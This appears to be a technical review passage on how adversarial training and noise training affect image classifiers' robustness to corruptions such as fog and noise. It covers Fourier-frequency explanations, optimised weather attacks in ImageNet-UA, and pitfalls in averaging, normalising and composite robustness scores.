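The term "adversarial training" can mislead readers looking for newer evidence. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), it means fine-tuning on common corruptions, with no attack involved. The experiments compare two families of corruptions and examine how the training changes a transformer's internal features, so they are evidence about transfer between corruptions.

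*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies attacks alongside a change in the data other than natural corruption. One of its examples is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against one kind of background and land birds against another. A network can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, then fail when the two no longer match. The paper treats the effect of adversarial training on such failures as a gap in earlier research. Good results on noisy pictures would not fill that gap, because noise leaves the misleading background in place.

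## How image frequencies explain the different results on noise and fog

Training on noise or attacks makes a network more accurate on noisy pictures and less accurate on foggy ones. The best-known explanation is based on the spatial frequency of the distortions, which is the number of times brightness rises and falls across a picture. A sky that pales towards the horizon has a low frequency, while fur and gravel have a high frequency because their brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

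### Splitting an image into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of regular waves of brightness. For one colour channel of $M$ by $N$ pixels, it computes

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}.$$

The magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ is the strength of the wave that repeats $u$ times in one direction and $v$ times in the other. The phase of $F(u,v)$ gives the position of the wave's crests. The inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly.

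A change to a picture has a spectrum too. Adding 0.1 to every pixel in a row of four changes only frequency zero, the average brightness. Adding +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1 to the same pixels changes only the highest frequency. Both changes have an L2 norm of 0.2. Independent random noise has, on average, the same energy (squared length) at every frequency.

### The spectra of the corruptions

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version at severity 3, took the Fourier transform of the difference, and averaged the magnitude at each frequency over all the validation images. Noise altered frequencies across the whole spectrum, many of the blurs mostly altered high frequencies, and fog and contrast loss mostly altered low frequencies.

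"High frequency" is a relative term here. Natural pictures have most of their energy at low frequencies, so noise spread evenly across frequencies is high-frequency by comparison. Contrast loss moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the change is a faint negative of the picture and has much the same spectrum.

Networks can learn to classify images from either low frequencies, which carry broad areas of colour, or high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered photographs. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and reached 50% when only fine detail that people could hardly see remained. They hypothesized that noise and attacks make fine detail unreliable during training, so the network comes to depend on low frequencies, which fog and contrast loss disturb.

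### Adding one frequency at a time

To test this, they compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a noise-trained and an adversarially trained one. They added a single wave to each image,

$$x'=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of one frequency with an L2 norm of 1, $v$ is the length of the change and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. A Fourier heat map shows the error rate for every frequency, with the lowest in the centre.

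With $v=4$, the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the very lowest. Noise training had the same effect on ImageNet. These waves are much larger than an attack's changes. A wave with an L2 norm of 4 in each colour channel peaks at about 0.18, compared with 0.03 for an attack with a budget of 8/255. Researchers still use these heat maps, and *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses them to compare networks after removing some of their weights.

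In a second test, Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise into different frequency bands, rescaled it to an L2 norm of 8 and added it to the images. When the noise contained only the nine lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did far better.

### Filters and the share of high-frequency energy

Noise training and adversarial training may change more than a network's use of frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore also put a fixed filter in front of a network to control which frequencies it received. They used a low-pass filter that removed fine detail and a high-pass filter that removed only one row and one column of the spectrum, including the average brightness.

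| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, no filter | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet, no filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

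The low-pass filter reproduces the pattern of gains and losses without any noise or attacks in training, which is good evidence that image frequencies explain the pattern. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter improved accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images.

The filter explains only part of noise training's accuracy gain on noisy images. It removes about 78% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies, but it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under shot noise by only 7 points, compared with 25 for noise training. The noise-trained network must also have learned to tolerate noise at the frequencies it still uses.

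Yin and colleagues then measured the share of each corruption's energy at high frequencies,

$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|_2^2}{\|C(x)-x\|_2^2},$$

where $C(x)$ is the corrupted image and $H$ is a high-pass filter. Their filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 channel, so evenly spread noise has a share of about 0.71. They plotted this share against each network's change in accuracy relative to the ordinary network. For noise training, adversarial training and the low-pass filter, the fitted lines slope upwards, with losses at low shares and gains at high ones.

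Individual corruptions can be far from the line. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 23 points under frosted-glass blur but barely changed it under motion blur, where noise training lowered it by nearly four points.

### The spectrum of an attack

Yin and colleagues generated adversarial changes with PGD rather than FGSM, and averaged the spectra of those that caused errors. Against the ordinary network, the changes were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they were high-frequency only by comparison with natural images. Against the adversarially trained network, they shifted to low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

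FGSM probably gives similar results. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed spectra for ordinary networks and for networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. Their results for FGSM and PGD were highly consistent.

An even spectrum means that removing fine detail should not stop an attacker, who can search among the remaining frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that leading ImageNet defences were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended networks, though the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did not have this weakness. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take both images and text. PGD at 8/255 was highly effective when restricted to either low or high frequencies.

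The spectrum of adversarial changes also depends on the data and the network. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that these changes are neither high- nor low-frequency in general. It calls the claim of a shift to low frequencies under adversarial training "not entirely true". *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that low-frequency changes did most of the damage on Tiny ImageNet, while both low- and high-frequency changes mattered on CIFAR-10.

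Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked networks with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and an older method, then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters. As the filters let through more fine detail, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Vision transformers classified attacked images less accurately than clean ones even when the filters left only low frequencies.

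Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies can protect convolutional networks. However, they did not adapt their attacks to the filter, so 40% is only a loose upper bound.

### Training on noise shaped like fog

Frequency alone does not seem to explain the results on fog, because training on low-frequency noise did not help. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise" by adding waves of random strength, matched at each frequency to the typical strength of the fog corruption. Training on it made the network less accurate in fog at every severity.

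| Accuracy in fog on CIFAR-10-C | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The same training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, so a better heat map does not guarantee better accuracy in fog. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) greatly reduced errors across the whole heat map by training on single waves. This result is also limited evidence of robustness to fog, because the heat map tests the kind of distortion the network trained on.

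Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse shading, because natural pictures hold most of their information at low frequencies. Fog noise also differs from fog in that its waves have the same strengths but a different arrangement. Simulated fog also fades the picture underneath, and independent noise doesn't.

Training on a different low-frequency distortion did help. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned an AugMix-trained network on changes in contrast. Its accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness changes, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. This reduced the average error under corruption from 40.9% to 39.1%, while fine-tuning on Gaussian noise and blur reduced it to 32.5%. But fine-tuning on noise and blur also raised the clean error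 to 13.2% and made the network less accurate on low-frequency corruptions.

They then averaged the predictions of a network specialised in high-frequency corruptions and one specialised in low-frequency ones. The pair had an average error of 25.9% on corrupted images from 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 29.0% for a pair in which both networks had trained on noise, blur and contrast. The high-frequency specialist also had a penalty on rapid variation in its first layer, so specialisation does not account for the whole difference.

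### AutoAugment

Yin and colleagues expected that more varied training images would avoid the trade-off. They tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image edits that an automated search chose for high accuracy on clean images. They removed the brightness and contrast edits because the benchmark tests those changes.

| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
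| Average accuracy | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE, ordinary network = 100 | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

AutoAugment improved accuracy on all of the 15 corruptions except pixelation. On 12 ImageNet corruptions applied in memory, it averaged 58.8% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for ordinary training and 57.4% for noise training. But noise training still did much better on noise, and the heat maps showed that AutoAugment made the network worse at some frequencies.

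Adversarial training improved average accuracy but worsened mCE, partly because it raised the error on brightened images to 13%, from the ordinary network's low baseline of 5%.

### Whether low-frequency reliance causes the losses in fog

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports the low-frequency shift in CLIP, a model trained on images and text. After adversarial fine-tuning, CLIP's first layer amplifies low frequencies and suppresses high ones. This does not prove that the shift causes either the robustness or the losses in fog. Several studies have tried to impose the shift directly.

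*How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) used a training penalty to make networks respond mainly to low frequencies. In some settings, the penalty made the networks more robust to attacks and high-frequency corruptions but somewhat less robust to low-frequency corruptions, as the frequency explanation predicts.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, got a different result in fog. They took the Fourier transform of the input gradient, the same gradient that FGSM uses, and computed the share $P_k$ of its power at each distance $k$ from frequency zero. For images $N$ pixels wide, they trained networks to minimise

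$$J(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on responding to middle and high frequencies. Another version of the penalty encouraged an even response across frequencies. The table gives accuracies on 25 ImageNet classes, with the corruptions at severity 2.

| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
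| Low-frequency penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Even response, $\lambda=0.5$ | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

Both the low-frequency penalty and adversarial training made networks most sensitive to low frequencies, but only adversarial training made accuracy collapse in fog. A shift to low frequencies therefore cannot explain the collapse by itself. The sensitivity measure gives each frequency's share of the gradient, so it cannot show whether a network has become less responsive to all frequencies. Fog and contrast loss both shrink the differences between pixels, and a network trained to ignore small differences may miss a faint object. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the fog and contrast results for both noise training and adversarial training.

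The shift also explains little of the robustness to attacks. Shao and colleagues scrambled the phases of all but the low frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. The resulting networks relied much more on low frequencies than the brain-aligned networks did, but were only modestly more robust to PGD. Among the brain-aligned networks and their controls, robustness correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with reliance on a band of middle frequencies that matters for human vision. But when Shao and colleagues trained networks to favour that band, robustness fell.

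The simpler claim, that a network loses accuracy when a corruption disturbs the frequencies it uses, has held up better. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks such as identifying fabrics and tissue samples, in which texture matters more than shape. Ordinary networks relied on a few low frequencies for these tasks, although higher ones were more informative. Even the mildest fog lowered accuracy by up to 70%, while Gaussian blur had little effect. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where the network relied on different frequencies more evenly, mild fog barely lowered accuracy.

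## What the difference between an attack score and a corruption score consists of

If a network scores 0% under attack and 60% in fog, the scores come from tests that differ in the shape of the distortion, how it is chosen, how large it is, and how the tester averages the results. Image frequency accounts for part of the difference in shape.

A single piece of notation covers both tests. Let $A(x,\delta)$ be a procedure that distorts the image $x$ according to a list of settings $\delta$. For FGSM, $A$ simply adds $\delta$ to the pixels. For simulated fog, $A$ is the fog generator, and $\delta$ holds the random numbers that shape the cloud pattern. For a classifier $f$, the corruption score is then an average over random $\delta$, and the attack score depends on the worst $\delta$ within a limit:

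$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(A(x,\delta))=y]\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{1}[f(A(x,\delta))=y].$$

| | FGSM | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of $\delta$ | From the network's gradient | At random |
| Shape, set by $A$ | Any pattern of pixel changes | 15 fixed kinds of damage |
| Size | One small ε | Five severities, usually much larger |
| Averaging | One altered copy per image | 75 copies per image, weighted by AlexNet's errors |

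An FGSM score and an ImageNet-C score differ on all four rows, so the gap between them cannot show which difference matters. An experiment that optimises fog or snow against the network changes the first row but keeps the shape of the corruption the same.

### Noise and weather, random and optimised

The table below gives accuracies for ordinarily trained ImageNet networks that classify 76% to 77% of clean photographs correctly.

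| | Random | Optimised against the network |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel can change separately | Shot noise: 42.9% | FGSM at 4/255: 39.0%; PGD at 4/255: 0.0% |
| Simulated weather | Fog: 57.2% | Snow: 0.1% |

The random results are for Yin and colleagues' unfiltered network, and the FGSM result is for Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3. The other two are for a ResNet-50 that Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues attacked with PGD and with optimised snow in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). The networks and test sets differ, so gaps of a few points between these results are not meaningful.

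The large gaps are still informative. Optimisation takes accuracy from around 50% to almost zero for both shapes, whereas the choice between noise and weather matters much less within either column. FGSM is the exception, leaving the network about as accurate as shot noise does, because it takes only one step and its changes are tiny. At a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation of the shot noise is roughly 6 to 26 times the attack's limit of 4/255.

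### Optimised weather in ImageNet-UA

The optimised snow comes from ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks against attacks they have not trained on. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks based on fog, snow, JPEG compression and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. Kaufmann and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title in 2023 and expanded the set to 19 attacks.

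Kaufmann and colleagues run PGD on the generator's settings $\delta$ instead of on the pixels, so the result is always an image that the generator could produce. This requires a differentiable version of each weather effect. The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, like the fog in ImageNet-C, but adjusts its parameters to make the network fail. The snow attack scatters flakes at random places and optimises their brightness and direction.

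Kaufmann and colleagues report that the unoptimised versions of their attacks, which use random settings, have a moderate effect, similar to that of common corruptions, while the optimised versions cause large drops in accuracy. In the original paper's examples, the optimised snowflakes are also fainter than the random ones. The likely cause of the extra errors is therefore the search for flakes that mislead this particular network, since heavier snow cannot explain them.

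The original benchmark tests each attack at six sizes. Kang and colleagues give the attack a random wrong label to aim for and let it run for 200 steps. They then compare the network's accuracy with the best accuracy that a ResNet-50 reached after adversarial training against the same attack, which they call ATA:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

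The division has the same purpose as dividing by AlexNet's errors in mCE, but here a higher score is better. The scores below are for 100 ImageNet classes.

| Network | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ attack | UAR, fog | UAR, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 2.7 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 95.1% | 6.1 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 95.9% | 2.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion training images | 97.1% | 3.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |

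With the division undone, the plain ResNet-50 has an average accuracy of about 12% in optimised fog, 8% in optimised snow and 1.6% under the L∞ attack. AugMix and the larger training set, neither of which involves training on attacks, roughly double the weather scores or come close to it, but the L∞ scores stay very low. The shape of the distortion therefore still matters when an attacker chooses it, and methods associated with handling ordinary corruptions better can also help against optimised weather.

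Adversarial training with an L2 budget raised the average UAR over six attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. It substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog. Adversarially trained networks also had trouble with random fog.

### The average can hide the worst attack

The 2023 version drops the division. Its main score is the average accuracy over eight attacks, each at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that the pictures kept their meaning at that strength. The attacks include snow but not fog, along with JPEG, Gabor noise and elastic warping. Others overlay wood-grain rings or coloured polygons, shift the colour channels in bands, or pixelate parts of the picture.

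| Network | Clean | L∞ PGD, 4/255 | Optimised snow | Mean of eight attacks | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, adversarial training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
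| ViT-base, adversarial training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 27.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

(Another table in the paper gives DINOv2 an L∞ accuracy of 27.7%, the same number as its mean, so one of the two figures is probably a slip.)

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, fails on every image under the L∞ attack but has nearly twice the mean score of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. A tester who used only L∞ attacks would rank the ResNet-50 higher. Resistance to small pixel changes is therefore a poor measure of resistance to attacks in general.

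The last column shows the effect of averaging the eight attack scores. Each score is already measured against an attacker who searches for the worst settings, but taking the mean treats the attacks like eight types of corruption. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base has a mean accuracy of 22.3%, but an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would reduce it to at most 2.5%. ConvNeXt-V2-large also falls behind the adversarially trained ResNet-50 when models are ranked by their lowest score. The mean suits a system that may face any of the attacks, but the lowest score is more appropriate if an opponent can try them all.

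### How strength decides which test looks harder

An FGSM test can look harder or easier than a noise test, depending on the strengths the tester picks. Existing results for Inception v3 come close to showing this. Ford and colleagues measured 40.3% accuracy in Gaussian noise, which is between the 40.7% and 39.0% that Kurakin and colleagues measured under FGSM at 2/255 and 4/255. These differences are too small to be strong evidence, since the two groups trained separate copies of the network.

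Suppose a linear CIFAR-10 classifier has weights of equal magnitude and labels every clean image correctly, and the images' distances from its decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ignoring clipping, FGSM moves each image $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}$ towards the boundary, so accuracy falls by about 22 percentage points for every 1/255 added to $\varepsilon$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes an error rate of about $0.4\sigma$.

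| Hypothetical accuracy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% (ε = 0.25/255) | 78% (1/255) | 13% (4/255) |
| Gaussian noise | 98% (σ = 0.04) | 96% (0.10) | 85% (0.38) |

With FGSM at 0.25/255 and noise at σ = 0.38, noise would do more damage to the classifier. With FGSM at 4/255 and noise at σ = 0.04, the same classifier would seem almost fully robust to noise and not at all robust to FGSM.

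Perturbations of equal L2 length lower accuracy by very different amounts, so matching the two tests by L2 length would not make their scores comparable. Kang and colleagues instead try to match attacks by difficulty. For each attack, the smallest size barely lowers the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, and the largest either pushes that network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. From this range they pick the six sizes at which trained networks' accuracy losses are closest to their losses under the L∞ attack.

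The matching is only partly successful. At the largest size, the best trained network scored 12.9% under the L∞ attack but 64.7% under optimised fog. Networks can evidently learn to classify images in this fog when they train on it. Dividing by ATA corrects for some of the mismatch.

### Accuracy curves

A better remedy is to publish accuracy over a range of strengths. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* does this for 55 ImageNet networks in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. It plots accuracy against ε under AutoAttack and against severity on ImageNet-C.

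To draw an attack curve, the researchers run a binary search for each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images that need a budget larger than ε. This saves computation, but it assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A larger FGSM step can pass over an error that a smaller step finds, so FGSM needs a separate run at each ε.

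The ranking of networks under attack can change with the attack budget, so accuracy needs to be plotted across a range of budgets. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained on attacks of that size scored 46.7%, while another trained at 16/255 scored 41.0%. At 8/255, the second network was more accurate. The paper attributes an earlier dispute over whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks to the different budgets the two sides used. On ImageNet-C, by contrast, the order of the networks was largely the same at every severity, so the choice of severity matters less for ranking them.

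A curve also makes mistakes easier to spot, because it has to meet the clean accuracy as the strength approaches zero. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) reports each network's highest and lowest accuracy under random noise, FGSM and PGD at strengths from 0.001 to 0.5. Its ResNet-50 classified 92.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but at most 51.2% with random noise added. Noise of strength 0.001 is far too weak to cause such a drop, so something else probably changed between the two tests, such as the scaling of the images. The paper's DenseNet also has identical figures for noise and FGSM on two of the four datasets. These results are too doubtful to show which test is harder.

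The average of a curve again depends on which strengths were chosen. A mean over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 gives half its weight to budgets of 2/255 or less, and a mean over evenly spaced budgets would be lower for most networks.

### Dividing by clean accuracy

Two accuracy curves are hard to compare when they start at different clean accuracies. One remedy, used by Laugros and colleagues, is to divide each curve by its clean accuracy, but the resulting ratio often favours weak networks.

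*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero, 2026) reports attack and corruption scores for four small networks. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight.

| PathMNIST | Clean | Under corruption | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.257 | 0.253 | 98% |
| ZACH-ViT | 0.461 | 0.443 | 96% |
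| TransMIL | 0.523 | 0.501 | 96% |

ABMIL keeps the largest share of its clean score but is by far the worst at classifying corrupted images. The ratio is still useful for telling whether a change to a network reduced the damage from corruption or only raised accuracy everywhere, as long as the clean score is reported with it.

### Whether the two tests rank networks alike

ARES-Bench gives FGSM accuracy at 4/255 and an ImageNet-C score for 19 adversarially trained networks. The two rankings are very similar, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94 (identical orders would give 1). Swin-L, a large transformer, comes first in both, and three ResNet-50s take the last three places in both.

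Clean accuracy explains most of this agreement. Its rank correlation is 0.96 with the corruption scores and 0.94 with the FGSM scores, so it predicts each of them about as well as they predict each other. The 19 networks range from small older designs to large recent ones, and the more accurate ones generally do better on both tests.

When the architecture stays the same and only the training changes, the two scores usually move in opposite directions.

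| Architecture | mCE, ordinary training | mCE, adversarial training | FGSM accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 44.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 59.6 | 81.5 | 51.8% |
| ViT-B | 65.7 | 63.4 | 55.9% |
| Swin-B | 54.4 | 60.7 | 63.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 44.6 | 59.3 | 63.9% |

Adversarial training worsened mCE in every architecture that also had a normally trained version, except ViT-B. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* suggests that attacked images act as extra training data for ViT, which needs more examples because it has fewer built-in assumptions about images. The paper calls the general pattern an inherent trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. That wording may be too strong, because the budget was always 4/255, and Kireev and colleagues found that smaller budgets can improve corruption scores, though only slightly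 on large photographs.

Ordinarily trained networks do not rank similarly on the two kinds of test either. The paper plots AutoAttack curves for eight of them together, and ViT-L resisted larger attack budgets best but came only fifth on ImageNet-C. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved corruption scores for both ViT and Swin, but it made ViT more robust to attack and Swin less so.

Adversarial training can even make corruptions harder for a network than the attack. Swin-L scored 65.9% under FGSM at 4/255, while its mCE of 56.6 corresponds to roughly 55% accuracy on corrupted images, using AlexNet's average error for the conversion. It does better under the attack because it was trained against attacks of exactly that size.

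The FGSM figures are less certain than the corruption figures. Each FGSM score is based on 1,000 images, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way. Six of the 19 networks scored between 51.1% and 51.8%, effectively a tie, yet their mCEs range from 71.5 to 82.5. The paper also gives two FGSM accuracies for what appears to be the same Swin-B, 63.2% and 73.4%, and two for ViT-B, 55.9% and 69.2%, with matching PGD and AutoAttack results. Using the higher pair lowers the rank correlation only to 0.92, so the overall agreement does not depend on which pair is right.

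### Medical and satellite images

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested networks with fewer than a million weights each. They trained every network five times on each of seven medical datasets, using only 50 images per class. ZACH-ViT, their own design, is a transformer that receives no information about each patch's position in the image. The corruption score averages results over five types of corruption at three severities, and the attack scores average results over budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives each network's average rank over the seven datasets, where 1 is best.

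| Mean rank | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The networks rank in the same order on clean and corrupted images. Under FGSM the two weaker networks swap places, and under PGD ABMIL moves from last to first. ABMIL's scores hardly fall between FGSM and PGD, while TransMIL's fall further. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, for example, ABMIL goes from 0.316 to 0.309 and TransMIL from 0.301 to 0.242. The top-ranked network therefore differs between FGSM and PGD tests with the same budgets.

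Most of these differences could be due to chance. With four networks and seven datasets, the mean ranks of two networks must differ by about 1.77 to be significant at the 5% level under Nemenyi's test, a standard test for mean ranks. Only the gap between ZACH-ViT and Minimal-ViT on clean images is that large. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero make no formal comparison and warn against reading much into small differences. Their text names ABMIL as the best network under FGSM on blood-cell images, but it ranks last in their table.

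The study's results on BreastMNIST, a set of breast ultrasound images with two classes, clearly show how damage chosen to mislead a network differs from random damage. ZACH-ViT scored 0.642 on clean images, 0.639 under corruption and 0.103 under FGSM, while guessing would score 0.5. Random damage can destroy the information in a picture and leave a classifier guessing, but an attack can push its score well below chance by making its answers systematically wrong.

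In *DARN*, Yadav and Sawai (2025) report both tests on a task that assigns a class to every pixel of a satellite image. DARN is a decoder, the part of a network that turns extracted features into the final map, and it adjusts its regularisation to the difficulty of each image. Compared with a standard decoder on the same frozen network, it lowered the corruption error from 0.72 to 0.60, with similar gains for noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Its robustness score under FGSM at 8/255 was 7.5 points higher.

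DARN's win on both tests is weak evidence that the tests agree in general, because with only two systems, the same one would win two unrelated tests half the time. Each result comes from a single training run, and the paper reports the FGSM result only as a gain, which could be a rise from 5% to 12.5% or from 60% to 67.5%. The corruption error measures the loss in overlap between the predicted and correct regions, so it can't be compared with an mCE for classifiers.

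There is less evidence on models that combine images and text. In ARES-Bench, an adversarially trained ViT-B initialized from CLIP's image encoder scored 42.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 49.7% for a ViT-B without that initialization. This comparison covers only attacks and leaves out CLIP's text encoder, so it provides little evidence about how a complete vision-language model would rank on the two tests.

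### Composite scores built around FGSM

Some evaluations combine several tests into one number. The Security Posture Score in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* runs from 0 to 100 and gives its largest weight to FGSM:

$$\mathrm{SPS}=100\,(0.35\,s_{\mathrm{FGSM}}+0.25\,s_{\mathrm{MI}}+0.20\,s_{\mathrm{ECE}}+0.20\,s_{\mathrm{BA}}).$$

The other parts measure how hard it is to tell which patients' records the model was trained on ($s_{\mathrm{MI}}$), whether its predicted probabilities match real frequencies ($s_{\mathrm{ECE}}$), and how many fixed steps towards an example of the opposite class are needed to change its prediction ($s_{\mathrm{BA}}$). There is no corruption test. The models classify tables of patient measurements rather than images, but the problems would be the same for an image classifier.

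In a total score, a gain in one part can cancel a loss in another. In the paper's reference results for predicting deaths in intensive care, a logistic regression has an FGSM score of 0.767 and a total of 55.6. A random forest has an FGSM score of 0.324 but a total of 59.6, because better calibration adds 15 points and makes up for almost all of the loss under FGSM. Someone worried about manipulated inputs who compared only the totals would choose the random forest, even though it does worse under FGSM.

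The attack is also weak. Random forests and boosted trees have no usable gradients, so the test computes them on a substitute logistic regression and applies the result to the real model. A boosted-tree model trained on data altered by FGSM had a perfect FGSM score of 1.0 on both datasets. The paper acknowledges that the model may resist the attack or the substitute's gradients may never have pointed in a harmful direction, but elsewhere it treats the same result as confirmation that the defence works.

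That uncertainty can change a model's rating. On the breast cancer data, the boosted-tree model has a total of 90.4, and a total of 80 or more earns the rating "production". If a stronger attack lowered its FGSM score from 1.0 to below about 0.70, the same model would total less than 80 and be rated "conditional".

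## Whether either score predicts errors on real photographs

ImageNet-C and FGSM both use software to alter existing pictures. Someone who plans to use a classifier cares about its errors on photographs from a real camera, and sometimes about deliberate attempts to fool it. Corruption scores predict errors under real blur and snow fairly well, but they predict errors poorly for fog, night scenes and unfamiliar places. Attack scores predict very little about errors on ordinary photographs and matter mainly when an attacker can set the pixel values directly.

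### Natural shifts, corrected for clean accuracy

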